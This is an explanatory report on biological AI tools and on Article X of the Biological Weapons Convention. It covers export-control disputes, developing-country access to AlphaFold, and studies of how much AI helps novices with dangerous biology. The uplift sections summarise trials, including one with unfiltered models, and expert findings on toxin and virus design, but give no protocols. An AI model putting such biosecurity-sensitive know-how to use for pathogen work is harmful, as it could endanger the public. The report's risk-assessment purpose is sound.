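# Developing countries' access to biological AI tools, and whether AI biosecurity controls amount to technology denial

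## What are biological AI tools, and what does the bioweapons treaty say about sharing technology?

Biological AI tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, that predict, analyse or design molecules, genomes or organisms. Some policy papers call them biological design tools. Researchers use them to look for drug targets, design vaccines and work out what a mutation does. A few might also help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin, so developers and governments have begun to impose or propose restrictions. These include checking users' identities, withholding models from the public, blocking whole countries and controlling exports. The restrictions come amid an existing dispute over security controls on biotechnology. Since the 1990s, many developing countries have argued that the older controls keep peaceful technology from them, contrary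 to the treaty that bans biological weapons.

### What the tools do

The best-known biological AI tools predict the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for each region. A parasitologist who knows the gene for an enzyme but not the enzyme's structure can search the predicted structure for a pocket where a drug might bind.

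Protein design starts from a task, such as binding to one patch on the surface of the influenza virus, and works back to a protein that might do it. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a protein backbone that would fit the patch. A companion model, ProteinMPNN, then proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that backbone. Someone still has to make and test the protein, and many designs fail.

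Genome language models are trained on DNA in much the same way that chatbots are trained on text. The Arc Institute in California trained Evo 2 to predict the next letter of DNA, using some nine trillion letters from all the main branches of life. Because the model can recognize unusual sequences, geneticists can use it to estimate whether a mutation in the cancer gene BRCA1 is likely to do harm. It can also write new stretches of DNA.

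Other models predict the properties of pathogens. EVEscape, developed by researchers at Harvard and Oxford, estimates which mutations in a virus's proteins would help it evade human antibodies. Vaccine makers want these estimates to prepare for the next variant. Someone trying to defeat a vaccine would want them too, which is why proposals for restrictions often mention models of this kind.

General-purpose models such as Claude and GPT differ from biological AI tools. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Such a model can explain in prose how a toxin works, summarise the literature and suggest why an experiment failed, whereas AlphaFold returns coordinates, which are of little use to a person who cannot read them. Concern about general-purpose models is therefore mostly about novices,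 while concern about biological tools is mostly about what people who already have the skills could do next. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The distinction is becoming less clear, because a general-purpose model that works as an agent can operate a biological tool for its user.

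### What a developer can release or hold back

A developer can release a model's code, training data, or weights, or only let people use a running copy.

Code released without weights shows how a model works and, if the developer includes the training scripts, how to train one, but the user must still find the data and pay for the computing. The training data help people build a rival model or check what an existing one was trained on. Developers can also limit what a model can do by leaving material out of its training data. The Arc Institute, for example, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from Evo 2's training set so that the model would perform poorly on them.

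The most important part of a model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model on a private machine without supervision. They can also train it further, including on the data that the developer left out. A model is "open-weight" if anyone may download its weights, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and answers queries through a website or an API, which lets one program use another. The developer can then log queries, cap them, ask who is sending them, or cut off a user or a country. The user needs a working connection and depends on the developer to keep allowing access.

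DeepMind used several of these arrangements for AlphaFold 3 within a few months. When it published the model in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website that limited daily jobs and barred commercial work. Scientists protested that they could not check or build on the model without being able to run it themselves. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and offered the weights to academics who applied for them.

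Withholding part of a tool can also fail to stop others from reproducing it. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's weights but not its training code, and a group led from Columbia University wrote its own training code and built an equivalent, OpenFold, from scratch. Few laboratories in rich or poor countries have the expertise and computing power that this took.

### Articles I, III, IV and X

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists 189 states parties, which is nearly every country. Four of the treaty's 15 articles concern who may share biological technology with whom.

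Under Article I, each party agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Legality depends on purpose, and the treaty contains no list of forbidden microbes. A culture of anthrax that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory would be a breach in a weapons plant. Article IV requires each party to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the same activities on its territory and under its jurisdiction. The treaty binds only states, so the ban reaches companies, universities and individuals through the national laws that Article IV requires.

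Under Article III, parties promise not to transfer the forbidden items "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly", and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any state or group of states to make or acquire them. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) treats this article as a legal basis for export controls, together with UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to have such controls.

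Under Article X, parties undertake to facilitate, and have the right to take part in, the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials, along with "scientific and technological information", for peaceful purposes. They must also carry out the whole treaty in a way designed "to avoid hampering the economic or technological development" of its members. The drafters did not have model weights in mind in the early 1970s, and whether weights count as technological information is open to argument.

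Articles III and X are compatible as written, since one concerns weapons and the other peaceful uses, but they can conflict in practice because the same equipment serves both. Suppose a vaccine institute in a lower-income state orders a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes in bulk. The supplier's government has promised both to facilitate peaceful exchange and not to help anyone acquire a weapon. If it has doubts about the institute, it refuses the order and cites Article III. The institute's government protests and cites Article X, and both governments may be sincere. The supplier's government alone decides which use is more likely, and the treaty sets up no body to which the buyer can appeal. From 1995 to 2001, states tried and failed to negotiate a protocol that might have settled such disputes. Without one, *BWC Article X* (2025) explains, each state follows its own reading of what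 Article X requires.

Countries' readings of the clause have diverged over time. *BWC Article X* traces it to a 1971 Soviet-bloc draft, which largely copied the wording of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States outside both Cold War camps then proposed amendments to strengthen it. The clause gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join the treaty, and it met little opposition at the time. Developing countries later came to read it as requiring richer parties to actively support their development, rather than just avoid hindering it.

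Richard Guthrie's *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) describes Article X of the BWC as a bargain: states give up biological weapons and accept controls, and the controls must not hinder peaceful biology. Some delegations conclude that economic sanctions and refusals to license exports of peaceful goods breach the article. Others reject this and point to the difficulty of controlling goods that have both peaceful and weapons uses. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) notes that the treaty does not oblige any party to transfer technology. That seems right, since a duty to "facilitate" is weaker than a duty to supply. But it is hard to see how a government meets that duty by refusing a peaceful buyer without good reason, and the parties have never agreed on what a good reason is.

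### The Australia Group

Much of the anger over Article X is aimed at the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items. It began in 1985, after a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war found that ingredients and equipment had come from several western states (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). It added biological items at the start of the 1990s. The group has no charter, its guidelines are not legally binding, and it decides by consensus.

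Australia Group members agree on five lists of items to control, three of which cover biology: human and animal pathogens and toxins; plant pathogens; and equipment with both civil and military uses, along with related software and technology. An exporter must apply to its own government for a licence to sell a listed item abroad, and that government decides. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* describes what else members have agreed. They should refuse a licence where they suspect a weapons programme, and if another member has already refused a sale, they should consult that member before approving it. A "catch-all" rule lets them block the export of an unlisted item if the buyer might use it for weapons. Since 2002 the controls have also covered know-how shared by email, telephone or fax.

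The group has 42 member countries, plus the European Union. Most are European states or close allies of the United States, but Argentina joined in the early 1990s, Mexico in 2013 and India in 2018. Those three, along with Türkiye and Ukraine, are the five members that the World Bank has recently classed as middle-income. No low-income or African country is a member, and neither China nor Russia is. Non-members can declare that they follow the guidelines, but few have. Kazakhstan did in 2015, and the Australia Group (2026) reported that Albania and Montenegro did in 2025. Many more countries use the lists in their national laws without making a declaration, so the group's choices affect the rules of countries that had no say in them.

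The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc made up largely of lower-income states, argues that its members already made a binding promise in the BWC not to acquire biological weapons and should not also have to satisfy a self-appointed group of judges. According to the Arms Control Association, non-members also object that the group's entry criteria are too strict and that turning a country away amounts to accusing it of wanting such weapons. The group's deliberations are confidential, and Brockmann reports that it has had to counter an image as a secret and "cartel-like" body.

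The members reply that their guidelines commit them not to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons, and that without controls suppliers would lack the confidence to sell sensitive goods. Some governments cite studies in which countries that adopt export controls trade more in high technology. This correlation is weak evidence that controls encourage trade, since countries that already trade in such goods have the most reason to adopt controls.

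China has taken the wider complaint to the UN General Assembly three times, in resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology. SIPRI counts 78 votes in favour in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024. These totals are a poor measure of countries' views on biological controls, because the resolutions also covered nuclear, missile and conventional-arms controls, and China had its own dispute with the United States over semiconductors. The votes of the Australia Group's newer members are more informative. India and Mexico abstained each time, while Argentina abstained twice and voted against in 2024.

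### What "technology denial" can mean

Technology denial is the charge that supplier states use security controls to keep peaceful technology from developing countries. The Non-Aligned Movement makes this charge most forcefully, though often in other words. Its *BTWC Article X Compliance Mechanism for the Eighth Review Conference* (2016) refers to "denial cases" and "unjustified restrictions", describes some of the restrictions as politically motivated, and asks for a procedure to settle disputes over them. Uganda, speaking for the movement at the UN, called for biological cooperation "without restrictions" (Non-Aligned Movement, 2025).

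People who study the controls also use the phrase "technology denial", and not always as an accusation. *Technology Transfers Relevant to the BTWC* (2020) applies it to strategies that supplier states pursue and justify by Article III. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, treats denial as an ordinary instrument of statecraft and examines when it works. Writing for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, Goswami counts the Australia Group's biotechnology controls as a denial regime, but one that lets technology through because too many suppliers lie beyond its members' reach, even though the members cooperate well. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but if it is right, the controls cause considerable resentment while keeping fairly little from a determined buyer.

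The phrase "technology denial" covers at least four situations, which differ in who is responsible and what the remedy would be. The clearest is a state's refusal of a licence, where a named government makes a decision about a named buyer and Article X at least arguably applies. The Non-Aligned Movement had this situation in mind in 2016, when it asked for a way to settle disputes where "another State Party" has denied medicines, vaccines or equipment. Sanctions are similar, and SIPRI finds that they often matter more than export controls.

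A company may also refuse service, either by declining to open accounts in a country or by offering a biological model only to organisations it has vetted. It may do this because the law requires it, because it is being cautious, or because a small market offers too little business to justify the trouble. The buyer has no treaty claim against a private firm, and the firm's home government can say that it has not denied anyone the technology.

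Price can also limit access. A laboratory may be free to download a model but unable to afford the processors to run it or the reagents to test its predictions. "Denial" is a strained word for this, since no one has refused the laboratory anything, but the result for the researcher can be the same. Diplomats readily treat the two problems together. The 2016 paper asks for an end to restrictions and, in the same list of undertakings, for finance, equipment, reagents and training. Article X gives some support to the request for help, since it requires parties "in a position to do so" to cooperate in applying biology to the prevention of disease.

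Paperwork is the hardest of the four for outsiders to see, because the application may well be approved in the end. An applicant may have to prove an institutional affiliation, describe the intended use, name a responsible official and wait. The amount of paperwork also varies by country. Smith and colleagues explain that many governments issue general licences, which let an exporter ship certain goods to certain destinations with little more than record-keeping. Laboratories elsewhere must wait for a decision on an individual application, and a few months' delay can use up much of a one-year grant.

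## What have open tools such as AlphaFold done for researchers in lower-income states?

AlphaFold 2 is a useful test of what happens when researchers face almost no barriers to using a tool. Since 2021 anyone with a web browser has been able to look up its predictions without a licence application, a fee or an account. Researchers in lower-income states have used them heavily but have published far less with them than researchers in rich countries. DeepMind placed restrictions on its successor, AlphaFold 3, for what look like mostly commercial reasons.

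### What AlphaFold 2 replaced

Most of the laboratory work that AlphaFold 2 can replace is X-ray crystallography, the most common experimental method for finding a protein's structure. A laboratory makes the protein in quantity, gets it to form crystals and fires X-rays at them, often using a particle accelerator called a synchrotron. Many proteins do not crystallise. Africa has no synchrotron, so researchers there had to send their crystals abroad or travel with them.

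AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure by comparing its sequence with related sequences from other species. Positions that have changed together during evolution often touch in the folded protein, and a neural network trained on experimentally determined structures uses these patterns to calculate coordinates. Running the model can take hours on a powerful processor, but each protein needs only one run. In July 2021, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public data centre near Cambridge in England, began publishing the predicted structures.

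The AlphaFold database opened with about 350,000 predictions and now holds more than 240 million, covering most known proteins. Experiments had yielded about 180,000 structures before AlphaFold 2, according to Frontier Economics' *Open data* (2026), an evaluation commissioned by EMBL-EBI. Early additions to the database included the full protein sets of 17 organisms linked to neglected tropical diseases. The Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence lets anyone, including companies, copy, adapt and sell work based on the predictions if they credit the source.

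Looking up a protein structure in the AlphaFold database takes little computing power because the user's machine only downloads a small file and displays it. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* puts a bulk download at up to 23 terabytes, but a parasitologist studying one enzyme needs only that enzyme's page. For proteins not in the database, such as mutated forms, a free tool called ColabFold runs AlphaFold 2 from an online notebook.

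Free access still depends on someone maintaining the service. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the database fell several years behind UniProt, the standard catalogue of protein sequences, and so lacked newly described proteins until an update in 2025. Researchers also still need experiments. An Innovation Growth Lab analysis suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 per cent more new experimental structures, according to *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's own account of the tool's first five years. If so, the largest gains may go to people who already have a laboratory where they can follow up a prediction.

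### What DeepMind means by a user

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and colleagues report that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used the AlphaFold database, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. Hassabis and Google's James Manyika also gave the share as more than a third in a February 2026 commentary, according to TechBriefly's *AlphaFold database now covers 240 million protein structural predictions* (2026). An older Google DeepMind page, *Solving an extinction mystery*, gave over 600,000 out of 2 million. By these figures, the share went from roughly 30 per cent to roughly 33 per cent, but they are so rounded that it may not have changed.

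DeepMind gives few figures for single countries, but India ranks fourth in the world, with over 180,000 researchers using AlphaFold, according to *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026). More than a third of all users are in Asia-Pacific, according to Google's *Here's how researchers in Asia-Pacific are using AlphaFold*, but that region includes high-income countries such as Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

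These totals probably overstate the number of people, since visitors use the database without identifying themselves. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold privacy notice*, the site stores a de-identified internet (IP) address, the type of device and the country, and uses such data for usage statistics. A scientist with a desktop, a laptop and a phone may well count as three users, although a class sharing one university connection may count as one. The counting rule matters a good deal. In the same month that DeepMind announced over 3 million researchers, Bertoni and colleagues reported 4,501,953 "total users" of the website.

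Frontier Economics tried to correct for this across all of EMBL-EBI's services, about 30 databases including AlphaFold's. They received traffic from about 41 million IP addresses in 2024. After adjusting for shared connections, home working and people who appear under several addresses, the firm estimated about 520,000 direct users a year, or one person for every 80 addresses. That estimate is deliberately low, but even if the users had been entirely new each year since mid-2021, they would total only a little over two million by late 2025 across all 30 databases. That total is hard to reconcile with the figure of 3 million scientists using AlphaFold's database alone.

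Many users also viewed only a few structures. EMBL's *AlphaFold uses open data and AI to discover the 3D protein universe* reports that nearly one million early users viewed 3 million structures, about three each. This average doesn't show how many of them were doing research, since a malaria researcher may need only three structures and a curious student may click on just as many.

The lower-income share is more reliable than the total if the counting errors are similar everywhere. But it combines China, India and Brazil, which have large research systems, with countries such as Mali that have only a few structural biologists. A million users in "low- and middle-income countries" could include very few in the poorest ones.

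### What the publication record shows

Publications are a better guide to who has produced research with the tool. The table uses records of papers in molecular biology, microbiology, pharmacology and related fields from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. When a paper has authors from several countries, each country gets a fraction of the credit.

| Country | AlphaFold-related papers, 2019–2025 | Per 1,000 other papers in the same fields |
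|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,929 | 13.5 |
| China | 4,430 | 7.4 |
| India | 854 | 6.0 |
| Brazil | 221 | 4.1 |
| Argentina | 107 | 12.3 |
| South Africa | 57 | 6.2 |
| Bangladesh | 52 | 7.5 |
| Nigeria | 14 | 1.2 |
| Kenya | 3 | 1.8 |
| Uganda | 2 | 1.6 |

Lower-income states produce about a quarter of the world's AlphaFold-related papers, though they account for a third of DeepMind's users. China alone produces two-thirds of that quarter. National income does not explain all the differences between countries. Argentina nearly matches the American rate, and Bangladesh is level with China. Nigeria published more papers in these fields than South Africa did, but only a quarter as many related to AlphaFold. This may be partly because Nigerian biologists work more on topics where protein structure matters little. The smallest totals may also be unreliable, since in the same records South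 Sudan has over three times Kenya's output.

People close to the database have reached a similar conclusion. In *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption* (2026), Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues, who include staff of DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, cite DeepMind's own citation analysis, which found that researchers in lower-income states remain underrepresented even where the tools are free. They attribute this to shortages of computing, training and steady funding. The finding is credible partly because DeepMind and EMBL-EBI would have reason to prefer a happier one.

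However, *AI-qualizing Science*, a preprint based on papers in leading journals, finds that lower-ranked universities increased their share of high-impact protein research, and suggests that AlphaFold may be an equaliser. A lower-ranked university may still be in a rich country, so the finding is only weak evidence about researchers in countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh.

Frontier Economics compared papers that mention only the AlphaFold database with papers that cite only the AlphaFold 2 model. The database papers covered noticeably different topics and a wider range of them. Since early 2024, mentions of the database have kept growing, while mentions of the model have been roughly flat. The firm does not claim cause and effect, and it compared topics rather than countries, but the result fits the idea that publishing ready-made predictions reaches people who would never have run the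 model themselves.

### Research led from lower-income states

Alper and Taner Karagöl were undergraduates in Turkey when they taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials during the pandemic. According to Hassabis and colleagues, they had no earlier training in the subject and have since published 15 research papers. One protein they studied, EAAT1, sits in the membranes of brain cells and clears away the signalling chemical glutamate. Membrane proteins like this are hard to study because they tend to clump together in water, so the Karagöls used a method that swaps water-repelling amino acids for water-friendly ones and looked at the predicted shape of the altered protein. DeepMind's account shows the altered protein in a computer simulation, surrounded by water molecules, but does not mention anyone making it in a laboratory. The case is good evidence that free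 tools and teaching materials can bring in people the field would otherwise have missed. It also shows that researchers in middle-income countries work on more than tropical diseases.

Su Datt Lam's team at the National University of Malaysia studies melioidosis, a disease found locally. People usually catch it from contaminated soil or water, and it kills nearly 90,000 a year. The team uses AlphaFold to work out how proteins of the bacterium responsible, *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, help it survive and spread. Google writes that this is speeding up drug development, but names no drug candidate and gives no test results. Of the five such stories Google tells from the Asia-Pacific region, only Malaysia's is from a lower-income state. In the Taiwanese story, by contrast, the researchers predicted an exceptionally complex knotted protein and then confirmed it in the laboratory.

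*B. pseudomallei* is an ordinary public health problem for the Malaysian team, but it is also on the Australia Group's list of controlled pathogens, which means suppliers' governments regard it as a possible weapon. Any control that singles out work on listed pathogens will also affect researchers like these.

Research on a disease often takes place far from the people who catch it. Chagas disease, caused by the parasite *Trypanosoma cruzi*, is found mainly in Latin America. The two existing drugs work well soon after infection, when few patients have been diagnosed, but less well in the chronic stage. In *The Use of AlphaFold for In Silico Exploration of Drug Targets*, Ros-Lucas, Martinez-Peinado and colleagues (2022) searched the parasite's predicted proteins for places where a new drug might act. All five authors worked in Spain. The Barcelona group returned to the problem in *Integrating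 Molecular Similarity and AlphaFold-Based Structural Alignment for Target Discovery* (Ros-Lucas, Martínez-Peinado and colleagues, 2026), which combined comparisons of drug-like molecules with comparisons of predicted structures. The Rio de Janeiro office of the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit drug developer, was the only one of that paper's eight institutions in Latin America. Such research may one day benefit patients in Bolivia, but it does not build laboratories there.

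Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of New Anti‐Trypanosoma brucei Leads*, went further towards a drug, in this case for sleeping sickness, an African disease. They targeted CRK12, a protein the parasite needs to live. No experimental structure of CRK12 exists, so they worked from a computer model. They screened compounds against it on a computer, then ran laboratory tests, and reported new leads, meaning compounds worth developing further. The team works in Macao and in Guangzhou, in mainland China. China counts as a middle-income country, but it has large laboratories and the disease is not endemic there.

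None of these projects has yet produced a treatment, which is unsurprising because drug development commonly takes a decade or more and the database is five years old. So far they have helped researchers in lower-income states choose better experiments, publish papers and build skills. These gains are valuable but fall well short of the medicines that advocates of open tools often invoke.

### Training in Africa

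BioStruct-Africa, a non-profit registered in Sweden and Ghana, has taught structural biology to African scientists since 2017. In October 2024 it held a workshop on AlphaFold in Douala, Cameroon. Participants learned to predict a protein's structure and then screen libraries of small molecules against it, an early step in finding a drug. *Leveraging AlphaFold for innovation and sustainable health research in Africa* (Nji, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 100 people applied for 20 places. Nearly all the participants found the tool highly relevant to their research.

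The organisers also asked about the participants' plans. A substantial majority wanted to move to a richer country for a long period, and half were already taking steps to do so. They mentioned poor laboratories, lack of funding and few chances of practical training at home. The sample was only 20 people, and students keen enough to win a place may be unusually willing to move. But the answers raise the possibility that training people to use a free tool makes it easier for them to leave.

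BioStruct-Africa has since expanded. It trained 100 people in 2025 and aims to train and mentor 100 a year for a decade, according to its co-founder's letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology* (Nji, 2026). Nji disclosed that DeepMind helped to pay for the 2025 event. DeepMind also supported a workshop in Uganda that year for researchers from across East Africa. ACE Uganda offered them travel, accommodation and practice in applying AlphaFold to antimicrobial resistance and vaccine design (*AlphaFold Workshop Uganda 2025*, 2025).

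Short courses reliably make people feel more capable. After a two-day workshop described in The Sainsbury Laboratory's *Closing the gap*, participants' confidence that they could run a complete AlphaFold analysis rose from 0.8 to 4.2 out of 5. But Magaña and colleagues conclude from earlier programmes that one-off workshops rarely produce lasting expertise, whereas longer mentoring does. They also favour training local teachers, and the Sainsbury workshop prepared nine local facilitators to run later courses.

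### AlphaFold 3

Unlike its predecessor, AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands, the small molecules that make up most drugs. That makes it far more useful for designing medicines and far more valuable commercially. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, founded in 2021 and that Hassabis also runs.

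The AlphaFold 3 paper of May 2024 came with a written outline of the algorithm instead of working code. Non-commercial users of DeepMind's website, the AlphaFold Server, could at first run ten predictions a day. They could choose only from a short list of common ligands, so a chemist could not submit a new compound to see whether it would bind to a malaria protein. The terms of use also forbade training rival models on the results.

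Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter of protest, and days later DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024 under a licence that barred commercial use, and Google kept the right to refuse academics who asked for the weights.

Other groups had already begun building their own versions from the published description. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 in September 2024. Its website was open to commercial users from the start, and the company later allowed commercial use of the weights as well. In November, days after DeepMind released its code, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, with weights and training code that anyone may use for any purpose. The Chinese company ByteDance released Protenix, which it now also licenses for commercial use. In October 2025 the OpenFold Consortium,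 a group of academic laboratories and companies, released a preview of OpenFold3 on similar terms.

A start-up in Lagos or Dhaka that AlphaFold 3's terms exclude can therefore download Boltz-1 or OpenFold3 to search for drugs, if it can get the computing power. The first full substitute with no commercial restrictions took about six months to appear. Only one of the four models, Protenix, came from a lower-income state, and that state was China, which is hardly typical of the group. Researchers in most poorer countries regained access because well-funded groups elsewhere also wanted a model without AlphaFold 3's restrictions.

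Commerce explains DeepMind's restrictions better than biosecurity does. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's science work, told *Nature* in May 2024 that it had to balance wide access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. The terms fit that explanation because they separate users by whether they work for profit, which has little to do with whether they are dangerous. A vaccine manufacturer in Bangladesh could not use the server, while an academic with worse intentions could. DeepMind also banned commercial use of AlphaFold 2's weights until January 2022, although companies could use the predictions in the database for free.

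Biosecurity played some part in these restrictions. DeepMind said it consulted more than 50 experts, some of them in biosecurity, before releasing AlphaFold 3, and keeping a model on a server or asking for an academic affiliation makes anonymous use harder. But if the main aim had been to prevent misuse, the terms would probably set stricter conditions for work on dangerous pathogens and easier ones for known drug companies. They do neither, and DeepMind has not published a finding that the model was too dangerous to release.

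It is hard to say how much the server's limits have held back researchers in lower-income states. By November 2025 the server had produced more than 8 million predictions for what Hassabis and colleagues call "thousands of researchers", while they claim millions for the open database. The comparison is rough, because looking up a structure is easier than submitting a job and far more people need to do it.

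The newest tools are harder to access. Isomorphic has built what it calls a drug design engine, and in February 2026 it reported that the system was considerably more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on difficult cases. It released no code or weights and did not explain in detail how the system works, so this time outside groups have no published algorithm to copy. DeepMind has meanwhile begun arranging access country by country. Under a partnership announced the same month, researchers in India will be able to use AlphaGenome, its model of how mutations affect genes, and will receive training and mentoring.

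## How much could these tools help someone cause harm?

People who want to restrict biological AI on security grounds mainly fear that a general-purpose model might guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, or that a biological AI tool might help a trained scientist make something worse than anything found in nature. In the best test with beginners, AI gave little measurable help in a laboratory in mid-2025, though newer models would probably help more. There is less evidence about trained scientists, and it is mostly expert judgement about what a few tools could do.

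### Beginners and trained scientists

Pannu, a doctor at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a US congressional committee that help from general-purpose models increases the number of people capable of a biological attack (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, 2025). Specialists often describe biological tools, by contrast, as "raising the ceiling of harm", because future versions might help someone design a pandemic virus that evades existing vaccines. But Pannu said that only a narrow set of these tools currently warrants oversight.

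How much people gain from these tools depends on what they already know. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that someone with basic university biology may gain more from a general-purpose model than a complete beginner would, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. A state weapons programme would gain less in relative terms, since it already employs specialists, but it has the staff and equipment to use a small improvement.

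AI agents are starting to connect the two kinds of model. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could manage first interactions with biological tools, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, raised the same concern in July 2026. Chan and colleagues cite a case where Claude, on its own, designed new proteins to bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests confirmed the designs. This is ordinary drug research, but it used to require a specialist.

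### A trial with novices

Early studies, which mostly tested what people could plan on paper, found little difference between people with a general-purpose model and people with only the internet. Models have since become much better at answering biology questions. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. A high score on such a test does not show that a beginner with the same model could do the laboratory work.

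Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested how much AI models help novices with laboratory biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

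The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus common in gene therapy as the stand-in. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ranged from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

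Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. About 69 per cent of the AI group learned to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

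Many readers took the trial as evidence that hands-on skill is the main barrier. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, joining the right pieces of DNA. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the correct ones. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of them right. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their final attempt, 29 of those also chose a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

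The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than the 21 per cent (12 of 56) that the original coding implied. The higher figure may overstate beginners' ability, since those who chose correctly may also have been more capable, and it covers only one task. Still, the models had often given wrong advice on a problem that anyone could solve at a computer, and developers can correct such errors quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

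AI has already helped beginners a great deal with biology work done entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chan and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. In one long virology exercise, everyone received the key published paper at the start, which probably narrowed the gap.

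Experts interpret this evidence differently. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that amateurs could succeed, but made the risk plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions. Epoch AI's position fits the trial better. A null result with mid-2025 models is weak reassurance about late-2026 ones, but no one has shown that beginners using AI complete the whole process at a clearly higher rate than the internet group.

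Better evidence will be hard to get. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapons development could itself break national laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers use harmless substitutes. Governments also often classify what they learn about other states.

### What AI can and cannot design

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, assembled a committee to examine what biological AI tools add to the risk. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), considers three design problems of increasing difficulty.

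| Design problem | The committee's finding in 2025 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Toxins and other simple molecules | Tools can already design and redesign them | Harm would probably stay local |
| Making an existing pathogen more virulent | Tools may be able to model some specific features | Too little data, and many interacting causes |
| A wholly new virus | No available tool can do it | No suitable training data known to exist |

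A virus can cause harm on a larger scale than a toxin because it can spread beyond the people first exposed. For viruses, the committee regarded data as the main constraint. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that biologists had spent decades depositing in one standardised public archive. Nobody has built a comparable archive linking viral sequences to how well viruses spread or how ill they make people. The committee therefore advised the US government to watch for such a dataset and, if one appears, to test the relevant models.

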